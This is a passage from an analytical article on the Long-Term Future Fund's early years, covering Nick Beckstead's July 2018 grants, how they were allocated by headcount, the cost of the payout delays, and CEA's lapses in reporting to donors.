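# The Long-Term Future Fund's July 2018 grants, the last made by Nick Beckstead

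## The fund and its only manager, February 2017 to July 2018

The Long-Term Future Fund was a pool of charitable donations for improving humanity's long-term prospects, mainly by reducing the risk of global catastrophes, especially those that advanced artificial intelligence might cause. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity registered in Britain and the United States, launched it in February 2017 as one of four pools on a donation platform, EA Funds. Most of the donors belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Nick Beckstead alone chose every grant for the first year and a half. In July 2018, after months of public complaints about his handling of the money, he recommended his last grants, about $917,000 to four organisations. CEA handed the fund to a team that October. The fund has since closed and a Transformative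 AI Fund has replaced it, as EA Funds announced in *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

### What EA Funds was for

Vaughan (2017), in *EA Funds beta launch*, split the work of deciding where a gift will do the most good into four questions: which problems matter most, which interventions make headway on them, which charities carry out those interventions best, and which of those charities have a funding gap that nobody else is about to fill. The last two take the most time, because the answers change quickly and depend on what other funders intend to do. EA Funds was to be a kind of mutual fund for giving. Vaughan suggested that donors answer the first question themselves, since that is where their values and worldview make the biggest difference, and leave the rest to someone who works on such questions full-time.

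Some people in the movement were already delegating their giving decisions. In *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017), the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) pointed to the EA Giving Group, whose donors deferred to Beckstead, and to a donation lottery run by Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, in which a random draw decided who would allocate everyone's money. CEA hoped that many small donors acting together could have the sort of influence a large foundation has. A year and a half later, in an update for donors called *EA Funds* (2018), it described a more mundane motive. People set up recurring donations and then rarely look at them again, but a manager could keep looking on their behalf.

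CEA took the platform from concept to launch in under a month, during its time at the startup accelerator Y Combinator. It promised a three-month trial, with recurring donations and community feedback as the main tests of success. By April 2017, CEA was satisfied enough to continue. The *Update on Effective Altruism Funds* (2017) reported about $673,000 in donations, including $250,000 from a single new donor, and about $27,000 more each month in recurring donations. CEA had also asked donors how likely their donation was to do more good than the one they would otherwise have made. Only 23 people answered, giving a fairly lukewarm average of 7.6 on a scale from 0 to 10.

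### From donor to recipient

Donors chose on the website how to split a gift across the four funds, then made a single payment by card, bank transfer or PayPal. CEA issued one receipt, valid for tax relief in Britain or the United States.

From then on the money belonged to CEA. Vaughan compared the structure to a donor-advised fund, an account from which a charity makes grants on somebody else's advice. CEA set the donation aside, and the fund manager could recommend at any time where it should go. When Henry Stanley, a donor, asked CEA about the timing in January 2018, staff replied that managers had "a great deal of discretion" over when to give, an answer he quoted in *EA Funds hands out money very infrequently* (2018). CEA's trustees had to approve each recommendation before CEA paid the recipient.

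So Beckstead chose the recipients, but strictly he recommended grants rather than making them. A later round shows more clearly what CEA's check could catch. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) records two grants that the new team recommended and CEA declined to pay. One was $28,000 to give copies of a Harry Potter fan novel to winners of mathematics olympiads. The other, $20,000 to an individual for work on preventing burnout, did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals, and the applicant submitted a revised version in the next round.

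Vaughan told donors that all this required trust in CEA, which would have to use its own discretion in cases nobody had planned for. The launch post's examples included a manager resigning and a manager's term ending with money still in the fund.

### Four funds and three managers

CEA began with four funds and put the same person in charge of two of them. The funds' names changed during the first weeks (the Long-Term Future Fund was briefly called "Far Future"). The table uses the names from April 2017 and the donation figures from the *Update on Effective Altruism Funds*.

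| Fund | Manager | Employer | Donations by April 2017 | Recurring, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Health and Development | Elie Hassenfeld | GiveWell | $311,562 | $10,529 |
| Animal Welfare | Lewis Bollard | Open Philanthropy | $161,824 | $4,756 |
| Long-Term Future | Nick Beckstead | Open Philanthropy | $118,342 | $8,151 |
| EA Community | Nick Beckstead | Open Philanthropy | $74,704 | $3,156 |

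GiveWell researches charities, mostly in global health, and recommends a few of them to the public. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is much larger and gives away the money of a few very wealthy donors, mainly through the foundation Good Ventures. In 2017 it was already one of the largest funders in the areas the new funds covered.

CEA deliberately chose every manager from one of these two organizations. It respected their charity evaluation more than anyone else's, and their staff knew which grants Open Philanthropy was planning and therefore which gaps it would leave. Nobody knew how much money the platform would attract, and Vaughan added that if it attracted little, a capable outsider might feel obliged to spend weeks allocating it, whereas a program officer at Open Philanthropy was already studying the field and could do so with little extra work. This reasoning is sound for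 a small fund but applies less well to the one Beckstead was managing by the summer of 2018, which held most of a million dollars.

Vaughan expected the managers to find some grants that Open Philanthropy could not easily make. Some projects might be too unusual or risky for its reputation, and others might be too small or urgent to be worth putting through its approval process. Open Philanthropy also tried to limit its share of any one organisation's budget, so that the organisation would not depend on a single funder. A fund with money from other donors could top up a grantee that had reached the limit.

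A manager who found nothing of the kind could instead give the money to a charity that Open Philanthropy already supported, and Open Philanthropy could cut its own grant by the same amount. The charity would end up with the same total, and the donor would in effect have given to Open Philanthropy. The donation could then hardly do worse than Open Philanthropy's "last dollar", the least valuable one it would ever spend, and Vaughan thought that dollar might well do more good than a gift to the charities GiveWell recommends. But this argument holds only if Open Philanthropy makes the matching cut, and the same launch post promised that managers would try to avoid such swaps. By April CEA had also conceded that it had undersold the risk of having to trust Open Philanthropy for many decades, since it would probably take that long to spend its last dollar.

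Vaughan acknowledged that giving Open Philanthropy's staff control of more money could narrow the range of views behind funding decisions, and said the choice of managers was right only for a first version. The aim after the trial was for at most half the managers to come from Open Philanthropy. That had not happened by August 2018, when CEA wrote that it had become more worried about having managers exclusively from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell.

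### Beckstead and the original premise

Beckstead was a philosopher by training who wrote his doctoral dissertation on the moral importance of the far future. He had been a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford before he joined Open Philanthropy as a program officer. Through the EA Giving Group, he had also helped one large donor, and others who could give at least $5,000, find things to fund. According to Vaughan, the group was an early funder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute, Charity Entrepreneurship and Founders Pledge. CEA presented Beckstead's two new funds as a continuation of that work, open to people with less to give. Vaughan warned, however, that Open Philanthropy's recent arrival in these areas might make good opportunities harder to find.

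Beckstead was also a trustee of CEA. Both launch posts disclosed this, and Vaughan added in one of them that CEA had received a lot of money from the EA Giving Group. Beckstead sat on the board that had to approve his recommendations, and CEA could receive the grants he recommended. The disclosures linked the conflict to the community fund, where a grant to CEA was the obvious possibility, but CEA received money from both of his funds in 2018.

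In his statement on stepping down, which CEA printed in the August 2018 update, Beckstead described the premise of his role at the Long-Term Future Fund. He would use the fund for grants he favoured but could not make through his day job at Open Philanthropy, and the work would not demand "a substantial additional time investment" from him. Running the fund would take little time provided that suitable grants turned up in the course of his ordinary work, and they would turn up there only if Open Philanthropy kept leaving out things he wanted to fund.

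### The two grants before July 2018

The Long-Term Future Fund's first grant, to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), fits the premise quite well. Andrew Critch had just created BERI, a non-profit that offered administrative and technical help to researchers working on threats to humanity's survival. It was independent of any university so that it could act faster than one. Critch asked Beckstead for $50,000. On 21 March 2017, three weeks after the fund launched, it gave BERI all the money it held, $14,838.

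EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017) briefly gives Beckstead's reasons. The idea made sense to him, he knew Critch and believed Critch could carry it out, and he expected to be able to check in a year or two how useful BERI had been. He considered himself "a natural first funder to ask for new endeavors like this", so he did not look hard into whether someone else would have funded it.

The rest of the $50,000 came from the EA Giving Group and a personal donor-advised fund. Since Beckstead had these other pools to draw on, it is hard to say what the Long-Term Future Fund's donors added with their $14,838, and he noted that the case raised complex questions about interchangeable money. In July 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $403,890 to BERI, about 27 times the fund's contribution, for BERI's work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley (Open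 Philanthropy, 2017).

The EA Community Fund also made a single grant before the final round. It paid $83,264 on 15 January 2018 to EA Sweden, which builds up the movement in that country. CEA had a separate programme, EA Grants, for individuals and small projects. After it had made its selections, Beckstead discussed some of the applicants who had narrowly missed out with William MacAskill, a co-founder of CEA. MacAskill recommended an applicant named Markus, based on his earlier community building in Cambridge and Sweden and a conversation with him. Beckstead read the application, which contained a short plan, a CV and past work, and was inclined to agree. EA Funds' *December 2017* (2018) gives no further reasoning.

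Those two grants, totalling $98,102, were the only ones from either fund until the summer of 2018. Both went to young organisations and were based on personal acquaintance, Beckstead's in one case and MacAskill's in the other.

### The recipients of the final round

The last round, which Beckstead set out in EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018), went to older and better-known groups. Besides CEA there were four.

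- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, did mathematical and technical research on how to make AI systems more capable than humans act as their designers intend.
- The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), also in Berkeley, ran workshops on reasoning and decision-making, some of them for people considering work on AI risk.
- 80,000 Hours, legally a part of CEA at the time, researched which careers do the most good and advised people on choosing one.
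- Founders Pledge asked entrepreneurs to commit a share of what they would earn from selling their companies to charity, and advised them on where to give it; that July, the EA Newsletter (2018) carried news of its report on climate charities.

Founders Pledge drew on the Community Fund alone, so it is not among the four recipients of the $917,000.

### Dates

- **27–28 February 2017:** CEA publishes the launch post and opens EA Funds to donors.
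- **21 March 2017:** The Long-Term Future Fund pays its first grant, to BERI.
- **15 January 2018:** The EA Community Fund pays its first grant, to EA Sweden.
- **31 January 2018:** Stanley publishes his first complaint on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site.
- **4 April 2018:** Stanley publishes a second.
- **April 2018:** Beckstead posts an update on his plans for both funds.
- **July 2018:** Beckstead recommends his final grants.
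- **23 July 2018:** Another member of the movement publishes a long criticism of Beckstead's two funds on the EA Forum.
- **15 August 2018:** Payout date of the final grants.
- **27 October 2018:** CEA names the new teams in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing new EA Funds management teams*.

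## The July 2018 grants: amounts, recipients and reasons

On 23 July 2018, Gaensbauer (2018) complained on the EA Forum, in *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*, that most of the money in Beckstead's two funds was still unspent. Beckstead replied the same day that he had recently recommended grants that would use up all of it, so the criticism came slightly too late to affect them. He added that an influx of cryptocurrency donations had made granting the money a larger priority. EA Funds later gave the details in a payout report, posting the same text for each fund.

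### One decision for two funds

Beckstead chose the recipients for both funds together, and he asked readers to treat the grants as a single recommendation.

| Organisation | Long-Term Future Fund | Share of that fund | EA Community Fund | Both funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $488,994 | 53% | – | $488,994 |
| Founders Pledge | – | – | $393,939 | $393,939 |
| CEA | $162,537 | 18% | $56,061 | $218,598 |
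| CFAR | $174,021 | 19% | – | $174,021 |
| 80,000 Hours | $91,450 | 10% | $75,818 | $167,268 |
| **Total** | **$917,002** | **100%** | **$525,818** | **$1,442,820** |

The grants emptied both funds, although the total was somewhat smaller than the balances CEA had published in March. MIRI received more than half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money, and Founders Pledge received three quarters of the Community Fund's. The Long-Term Future Fund had made only one earlier grant, $14,838 to BERI, so this round accounts for about 98% of what it paid out under Beckstead.

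### Dividing the money by headcount

Beckstead wrote that the amounts were roughly proportional to the number of staff at each organisation, with "some skew towards MIRI" because donors had shown more interest in the Long-Term Future Fund. Donors had put 64% of the money into that fund, and he presumably wanted much of the excess to go to a group that worked directly on the fund's subject. He did not publish the staff numbers he used, but some of the grantees published enough about themselves to allow a rough check.

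During 2018, 80,000 Hours grew from 9.3 to 12.6 full-time equivalents, and CEA (2018) reported growing from 17 people to 20. Estimating MIRI's headcount takes more guesswork. In its fundraiser at the end of 2017, MIRI (2017) planned to hire around ten researchers over two years. It described this in a newsletter that December as doubling the research team, so it must have had about ten researchers already. By September 2018 it had announced two more and named five people in operations and support roles, which brings the total to 17, or perhaps 20 with senior managers.

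| Organisation | Both grants | Staff in 2018 | Dollars per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $488,994 | 17–20 (estimate) | $24,400–28,800 |
| 80,000 Hours | $167,268 | 9.3–12.6 | $13,300–18,000 |
| CEA | $218,598 | 17–20 | $10,900–12,900 |

The rule fits CEA and 80,000 Hours fairly well. MIRI received about twice as much per staff member as either, a larger difference than "some skew" suggests. To remove the gap, MIRI would have needed at least 33 staff, far more than estimated, and it still had only about 30 when it was budgeting for 2020. No mid-2018 staff count for CFAR or Founders Pledge has been found. At the rates CEA and 80,000 Hours received, CFAR's grant would match a staff of 10 to 16 and Founders Pledge's a staff of 22 to 36.

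CEA's grant fits the rule less closely than its total suggests. Beckstead may have based the size of the grant on CEA's headcount, but about three quarters of the money was for a new project, not for the employees he was counting. The remaining $56,061 comes to only about $3,000 per employee.

Splitting the money by headcount also ignores differences in how much each of the five organisations would do with an extra dollar. This makes more sense here than in most grant rounds because Beckstead wanted the money to make each employee's working time more productive, and an organisation with twice the staff has about twice as much time to save.

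### The productivity argument

Beckstead needed a reason to give more money to organisations that were already fairly well funded. His reasoning, spelled out a little more fully than he did it himself, was this:

- The grantees' work was "much less funding constrained than it used to be", so more money for their usual programmes would achieve less than it once had.
- They were spending too little on saving their employees' time, considering what that time was worth.
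- Spending more on it would also make the staff more satisfied.
- They should therefore look for ways to turn money into working time, for instance by subsidising childcare or better electronics.

He did not require them to do any of this. They could pursue the same aim indirectly by raising salaries, or spend the money on something else if they thought that was better.

The claim about funding looks right. In its review of 2018, 80,000 Hours wrote that a lack of skills was holding back the areas it cared about more than a lack of money was. In November 2018 MIRI (2018) had reserves for about a year and a half. Both were less short of money than before, but they were still asking donors for more. 80,000 Hours wanted another $400,000 to reach its target of $4.7 million, and MIRI wanted at least $500,000.

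Some evidence also supports the claim that the grantees were underspending on their staff. Some MIRI employees had asked for fairly low salaries to keep the institute's costs down, and according to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), it had been paying some of them well below market rates. MIRI concluded in 2018 that this no longer made much sense for the team's productivity or the employees' well-being. CEA (2018) also wanted to bring its salaries closer to those of comparable organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area, but it already had money for that from a £2 million grant that Open Philanthropy had just announced.

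The two claims are hard to reconcile. If these organisations had money and still skimped on pay and childcare, a lack of money can't have been the whole reason. Perhaps they worried about how such spending would look to donors, or had kept habits from when they had less money. In that case, Beckstead's suggestion may have helped more than the money, and he could have made it without awarding grants. At MIRI, a lack of money seems to have been at least part of the reason, since employees had accepted low pay to save money and MIRI raised some salaries once large donations came in. Beckstead did not discuss any of this or estimate how much working time $1.4 million might buy.

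In a comment that Gaensbauer posted for them, an anonymous member of the movement called the reasons "perfunctory" and thought them so thin that they might be a joke or an insult. They said Beckstead had justified more than $1 million in grants with one paragraph and four bullet points, which anybody with a passing knowledge of the best-known organisations could have written in three minutes. They also argued that if the best he could hope for was new electronics and childcare, the field must have all the money it could use.

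The complaint that the report is too short is fair. Beckstead referred readers to Open Philanthropy's write-ups for his opinion of each organisation, but those write-ups concerned other grants. A donor who followed the links could learn why he thought well of MIRI, but not why it should get another $488,994 in August 2018.

The conclusion that the field had plenty of money goes further than the evidence. Beckstead was writing about the organisations he had chosen, and a new two-person project can have no funding even when a well-known institute has enough. Gaensbauer said he knew of several organisations in these areas that wanted to expand.

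He also defended the idea of spending on staff, although he was the fund's most persistent critic that summer. He argued that people at these organisations give up other careers to work on causes few outsiders care about, and that it is normal for their pay and benefits to rise over time. Their work builds on earlier work, so they become more valuable the longer they stay and are worth keeping. He thought it unfair to be outraged that they were not ascetics. But he treated as a separate question whether the money would have done more as seed funding for new projects, since established organisations could have raised money for better benefits themselves. I think the anonymous complaint depends on that question, which a defence of fair pay does not answer.

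### No money for universities

Beckstead did not consider any group based at a university. He believed that university regulations would make it hard for such groups to spend money on saving time.

A philosopher of science objected in the discussion under Gaensbauer's post that teaching takes up a lot of researchers' time, and universities can use a grant to pay somebody else to do it. Some European Research Council grants allow for this. Universities can also buy better equipment, which was one of Beckstead's own examples. The philosopher suspected a wider distrust of academia among people working on AI risk, but did not claim that Beckstead shared it. They were bothered that outsiders could not tell which university projects had lost out, or how good those projects were.

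The head of operations at the Global Priorities Institute, a research group at Oxford University, backed Beckstead. Oxford would not let the institute pay for its employees' childcare directly, and the university's standard pay scale prevented the institute from raising their salaries to cover it. The head of operations concluded that Beckstead's stated reason was the true one and that it was justified in at least some cases. They also disclosed that Open Philanthropy was the institute's largest donor and that Beckstead had decided to make that grant. These ties are a reason for some caution about the general endorsement, but much less about the pay scale, which is a fact about Oxford.

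The philosopher replied, correctly it seems, that this still left teaching and equipment. Oxford's rules are a good reason not to offer its researchers childcare money, but a weaker reason to leave out every university without asking what each could do. Beckstead left universities out because he had decided to pay for staff time and thought they would find it hardest to buy. He did not base the decision on the quality of their research. Hostility to academia is also an unlikely explanation. Someone spending the summer at Open Philanthropy pointed out that Beckstead had a doctorate himself and that his employer had funded a great deal of academic research.

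### A CEA trustee's grants to CEA

CEA and 80,000 Hours were the only organisations to receive money from both funds. 80,000 Hours was legally part of CEA, a charity on whose board Beckstead sat, so CEA received $385,866 in all, or 27% of the combined total.

Gaensbauer's main concern was that paying the same organisations from both funds blurred the difference between the funds' purposes. He argued that each fund should look for the best grants by its own standard. A group that was good at building the movement but had no special interest in the far future might conclude that it had to show such an interest to get funding.

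Gaensbauer did not allege bad faith. CEA had disclosed Beckstead's position from the beginning, and Gaensbauer did not regard the grants as a conflict of interest, because he trusted that Beckstead honestly thought them the best ones. But a conflict of interest exists even if the grantmaker is sincere and doesn't give in to it. Another commenter put the point better, arguing that the reasons were too slight for a payment of this size, especially when the grantmaker was this close to one of the recipients. The commenter called this "obvious good governance" and said it implied no distrust of Beckstead's integrity.

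Beckstead explained that several of the grantees worked on both effective altruism and the long-term future, and so could qualify for either fund. He gave this as part of the reason 80,000 Hours received two grants. For CEA, he only named the project that the Long-Term Future Fund's money would support. The payout report has no information on whether he stepped aside when the trustees considered CEA's grants.

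### What the grantees did with the money

MIRI announced its grant in September 2018 as money chiefly for "organizational efficiency and staff productivity", so it had accepted Beckstead's suggestion. It did not list what it bought, but its accounts for the year include spending of the kind he had in mind. MIRI spent just over $3.75 million in 2018, compared with a projection of about $2.8 million. The extra spending included higher salaries and about $300,000 to secure, renovate and fit out a new office where researchers would face fewer distractions. Other extra spending was for recruitment, including about $170,000 for nine research interns.

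MIRI attributed all this to the surge of donations at the end of 2017 and the support that followed, and did not credit Beckstead's grant in particular. It raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, about $1.35 million more than it spent, so it could have paid for the office and the raises without the Long-Term Future Fund. The most likely immediate effect of the $488,994 was to leave MIRI with larger reserves at the end of the year, which may have made it more willing to hire.

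CEA's $162,537 grant was for a new project to expand academic research on global priorities, the study of how to use limited resources to do the most good. The research would focus on longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future should be a leading moral priority. The project was the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research. According to the wiki entry *Forethought Foundation*, William MacAskill founded it within CEA in 2018, and it shut down in 2024.

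Late in 2018 Forethought was offering £5,000 a year to graduate students in philosophy and economics and planning larger research grants. It also meant to help the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, partly by saving its staff time. As a charity outside the university, Forethought could do some things for Oxford's researchers that the university's rules made difficult. It had raised £450,000 of the £1.5 million it wanted for its first two years. Beckstead's grant was worth roughly £125,000, more than a quarter of the sum raised, if that sum included it. No other grant in the round helped to start something new, although this one went to an established charity, and one of that charity's founders ran the project.

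CFAR, 80,000 Hours and Founders Pledge do not appear to have published accounts of how they used the money, nor does CEA for its other $56,061. The two grants to 80,000 Hours were equal to about 12% of the $1.4 million it spent in 2018. CFAR (2019) reported that from 2018 it gave about a third of its staff time to workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, which it ran with MIRI. This describes CFAR's work while it had the grant, but does not show whether the money went towards childcare or better laptops.

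Beckstead had expected to check later how useful BERI was, but he set out no such check for the July 2018 grants. Such a check would have been difficult, because he hoped the grants would give several dozen people some extra working time each, and their organisations were free to spend the money on something else.

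## The cost of slow grants and missed updates

Some of the money in these grants had been waiting since the spring of 2017. By the payout date, donors had been complaining for more than six months that the money was sitting idle and that nobody told them why or for how long. These are separate problems, though donors tended to treat them as one, since a manager can hold donations for a good reason and tell donors what it is. Beckstead did poorly on both counts, but the case against him and CEA is much stronger on the failure to communicate.

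### The price of waiting

Stanley liked the idea of EA Funds and had given through the platform himself. In *EA Funds hands out money very infrequently*, his post of January 2018, he listed what each fund still held. The Long-Term Future Fund had $348,167. A commenter pointed out that this was 95% of everything donors had ever put into it, and CEA was holding it as cash. In April, when many British donors were choosing charities before the tax year ended, Stanley came back with a fuller argument:

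- Charities would rather have money now than later. A survey put the difference at 12% a year.
- Cash earned nothing, while three-month US Treasury bonds were paying about 1.7% a year.
- Without a schedule, donors couldn't judge whether to give to a charity directly instead.
- The longer a manager held the money, the further the manager's aims might drift from the donors'. Stanley thought this was the weakest of his points.

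He wanted managers to pay out regularly, perhaps every three months, and to keep the rest in something safe such as government bonds. If a manager was too busy to choose, the money could go to the leading charities in the field until the manager had time to look again.

The 12% comes from 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), a survey of leaders at 17 organisations. At that rate, an organisation values $100 today as much as $112 in a year. The figure is an average weighted by organisation size. The median was 14%, and the 17 answers ranged from 3% to 44%.

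The payout came on 15 August, 196 days after Stanley published the balance on 31 January. On the survey's definition, the delay reduced the value of the $348,167 to the recipients by about $20,600. Stanley described the rate slightly differently, as a 12% discount on money that arrives a year late, which makes the loss about $23,100. Investing the cash in Treasuries would have earned about $3,200, less than a sixth of either loss.

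| Yearly discount rate | Where it comes from | Value lost in 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Lowest answer, 2017 | $5,500 |
| 12% | Size-weighted average, 2017 | $20,600 |
| 14% | Median, 2017 | $23,700 |
| 16% | Median, 2018 | $26,700 |
| 44% | Highest answer, 2017 | $61,900 |

The delay in this example starts in January, although much of the money had arrived earlier. A dollar given in April 2017 sat unused for sixteen months and lost about 14 cents of its value at the 12% rate.

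Stanley himself found 12% surprisingly high, given how much money Open Philanthropy had for these organisations. His doubt was justified, because the highest rates, according to 80,000 Hours, came from early-stage projects that could run out of money. Beckstead's recipients were in a very different position, and MIRI, which received the most, had large reserves. All four of the fund's recipients took part in the survey, but the published rates are anonymous. For organisations like these, a figure near the top of the table seems more plausible than one near the bottom.

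The 2018 median comes from 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), which repeated the survey that June. 80,000 Hours had "very low confidence" in the discount rates this time and advised against major changes of plan based on them. An organisation about to close for lack of money may have a very high discount rate, but that matters to the wider movement only if keeping it open is among the best uses of money.

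CEA also argued for patience in its August update, writing that managers should give when they see good opportunities and that a good grant made later is likely to be better than a rushed one, at least until discounting cancels the difference. At a 12% discount rate, a grant made in August had to be about 6% better than one made in January to justify the wait. A manager who used the time to search or investigate could easily find a grant that much better. But this argument applies only to deliberate waiting, and Beckstead's delay was mostly not deliberate. He gave the money to well-known organisations he had supported before, and he had told donors in April that he was a few months behind his own schedule.

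The complaint about interest is weaker. One commenter on CEA's update guessed that setting up an investment account would take several person-months, which staff could better spend on other features. Another thought that a week a year would be enough and that $2 million in the stock market might return $40,000 to $140,000. A third pointed out that a charity has to deal with identity checks, accounting and compliance that an individual investor can mostly ignore. On the balances Stanley listed, all four funds together would have earned about $19,000 a year in Treasury bonds, which could justify a week of somebody's time but probably not several months.

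In its 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours invited people to propose funds that might do as much good as the existing ones. One anonymous respondent wanted a fund run by someone sensible "with more bandwidth than Nick Beckstead", and valued $600 given to it as highly as $1,000 given to his Community Fund. That makes the imagined fund two thirds better per dollar, a gap about ten times the loss from the delay since January. This is one person's quick guess, but it suggests that a shortage of attention may have done more harm than the delay. The leaders surveyed did not think badly of Beckstead's funds overall. Eighteen of 28 respondents thought the Long-Term Future Fund was the most cost-effective of the four, though some of the people surveyed worked at organisations it might fund.

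### Which balance was right

The $348,167 figure was probably too low by the time most people read it. Stanley's April post repeated the January figures for all four funds because the website had nothing newer. He listed $497,957 for the Global Health and Development Fund. According to GiveWell, its executive director, Elie Hassenfeld, recommended that same month granting out the $1.5 million the fund held, which was three times Stanley's figure.

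In July, Gaensbauer had a later figure for the Long-Term Future Fund, more than $1 million as of April, and concluded that the fund had grown sharply within a few months. Some of that growth was real, since donors who had profited from the cryptocurrency boom at the end of 2017 gave some of their gains to EA Funds, but some may only have reflected late updates to the website.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had also overstated the funds' March balances by including gifts that donors had reported but not yet paid. It explained in August that several large gifts reported in December were from people trying out the website. The Animal Welfare Fund was the worst affected, with more than $500,000 of reported gifts that CEA had not received. A commenter had noticed that Beckstead's final grants came to 10–15% less than his funds had supposedly held in March, even though new donations must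 have come in since.

At 12% a year, the delay from 31 January to August cost at most about $54,000, which assumes the whole final payout of $917,002 was already in the fund on 31 January. If that rate is right, the true cost was probably between $20,600 and $54,000. It would have been lower if the recipients needed the money less urgently than the survey suggests.

### What donors heard

Beckstead published an update in April because the funds had grown and people were worried about how rarely he made grants and reported on them. He was behind on a schedule that had never been public. He expected to recommend grants using all the available money by 1 July, and probably within a month. After that he would make grants about once a year. Each time he would either spend most of the money or write to say he had decided to hold it. He did not yet know when in 2019 the next round would be.

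This was an improvement, since donors finally had a date. He missed it slightly, recommending the grants in July. But when Gaensbauer wrote on 22 July, three weeks after the deadline, donors still hadn't heard whether he had recommended any grants.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was worse at keeping its own promises. The staff member responsible for EA Funds replied to Stanley's April post that many of his points seemed valid, and expected to publish a longer response in the next couple of weeks. Another employee told Gaensbauer by email that improvements and updates should come before July. CEA did not publish its post until August, when it disclosed that it had given EA Funds a lower priority early in 2018 and moved staff to other projects. It had neglected, among other things, to check in regularly with the fund managers. CEA decided at a staff retreat in mid-June to resume this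 work. It told nobody outside because it wanted to solve the problems and have something positive to announce first, and it regretted waiting.

CEA also revealed that Beckstead, when he drafted the April update, had said he was interested in stepping down, and that the search for successors began in late May. Donors hadn't known any of this. The April update gave them a plan for 2019, and in July Beckstead still wrote that he had no plans to change the focus or frequency of his grants, though he added that a manager with more time was under consideration. He may not have wanted to announce a departure before CEA had found a replacement, but a donor deciding in June whether to continue a monthly gift would surely have wanted to know.

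In a long post on 23 July, Gaensbauer asked Beckstead or CEA's executives for a new public plan, asked CEA to consider hiring more managers, and asked donors to tell CEA what they would like the funds to support. He also asked people to stop giving to Beckstead's two funds until at least one of these things happened.

One donor, who had given to the Long-Term Future Fund every month for over a year to avoid the work of investigating charities, said they would now cancel. They might invest the money instead and wait for something promising. CEA had built the platform for this kind of donor. Their loss of confidence extended to EA organisations "of any sort".

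Other commenters worried that readers would think badly of Beckstead. One, who had upvoted the post, wrote an "Ode to Nick Beckstead" that credited him with directing more money towards AI safety than almost anybody and praised his fairness and kindness. The commenter disclosed that CEA had just offered a grant to the organisation they worked for. A donor who had once worked at CEA said they were grateful to leave their decisions to someone who spent his working life on such questions, among well-informed colleagues. These are good reasons to trust his judgement about where money should go, but they don't explain why his donors had to wait until April for a timetable. Gaensbauer replied that he had no complaint about Beckstead's character and held CEA responsible.

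### The other two managers

Lewis Bollard and Hassenfeld also managed their funds alongside demanding jobs in grantmaking, so a busy manager does not by itself explain the silence.

Bollard was the quickest. His first round, in EA Funds' *April 2017* (2017), paid $180,000 to nine groups less than seven weeks after the launch. He said he wanted to show donors the kind of thing he was likely to support. EA Funds' *November 2017* (2017) records another $150,000, paid in January 2018. In EA Funds' *March 2018* (2018), he announced $750,000 more and told donors to expect another round in the next few months. That round paid $1,205,000 to 15 groups on 1 August.

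Granting money quickly could mean making more conventional grants. In EA Funds' *June 2018* (2018), Bollard called his largest grant of that last round, $500,000 to Animal Charity Evaluators, unusually large and conventional for the fund. He said he made it because he did not want the money to "sit idle" while he looked for smaller and more unusual opportunities. Beckstead's July grants were just as conventional, but Bollard gave a separate explanation for almost every group, including his doubts about some of them. His donors could still miss the news, because he announced the round on Facebook in June and CEA had not put it on the fund's page a month later.

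Hassenfeld is a better comparison, because he made few grants and his fund held more in January than the Long-Term Future Fund did. Unlike Beckstead, he replied under *EA Funds hands out money very infrequently*, writing that he would consider paying out whenever GiveWell allocated its own discretionary money, normally four times a year. He laid out the disadvantages of giving through his fund and asked donors whether he should keep about $500,000 back for unusual opportunities. One replied that this was too much for a fund of that size. In April he considered holding some money for investigations still in progress, but decided to pay out the full $1.5 million because he expected to find other funding if those projects turned out well. His short report, EA Funds' *April 2018* (2018), gives that reasoning in a few sentences, and Beckstead could have written something similar at any point in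 2017.

### CEA's later account and an outside review

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) eventually accepted most of the complaint. In *Mistakes we've made*, it acknowledges that some funds paid out less often than people expected during the first 21 months, and that it published the post it had promised in April 2018 only in August, after another public complaint. It blames the slow pace partly on having a single manager for each fund, with Beckstead running two. It also says that, until 2019, it failed to update donors regularly and fund balances were often out of date.

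An outside critic reviewed all of CEA's community projects in September 2022, after CEA staff had checked a draft, and was harsher about EA Funds. CEA had promised at the launch to send every donor a quarterly update but did not. Its published plans for 2018 described substantial improvements to the platform and did not indicate that CEA was about to move staff away. The critic thought the new managers and regular schedule introduced in October 2018 had fixed the problem of slow grants.

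The reporting problems lasted longer. The critic, a donor, had received only sporadic emails about where the money went, although CEA claimed to have fixed this. EA Funds had become independent of CEA's management by then, but its website still showed no payouts from several funds for over a year. In April 2022, a representative of the Long-Term Future Fund said its next grant report would probably be out within a few weeks, but it didn't appear until mid-August.

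## Overlap with Open Philanthropy, new projects and the change to a team

Before the funds had paid out anything, donors questioned whether the Long-Term Future Fund would have much to do. Beckstead already recommended grants in the same fields for Open Philanthropy, which had much more money and might pay for whatever he favoured. Quicker grants and better reports would not have answered this doubt.

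### The overlap argument

One commenter made this case when CEA first announced the funds, and came back to it in July 2018 under Gaensbauer's post. It has four steps:

- Beckstead directs two pools of money meant for the same causes.
- Open Philanthropy, the larger pool, is spending less than its budget.
- It will usually fund the groups he recommends.
- An extra dollar for his fund may therefore add nothing to what charities receive, because Open Philanthropy would have paid anyway.

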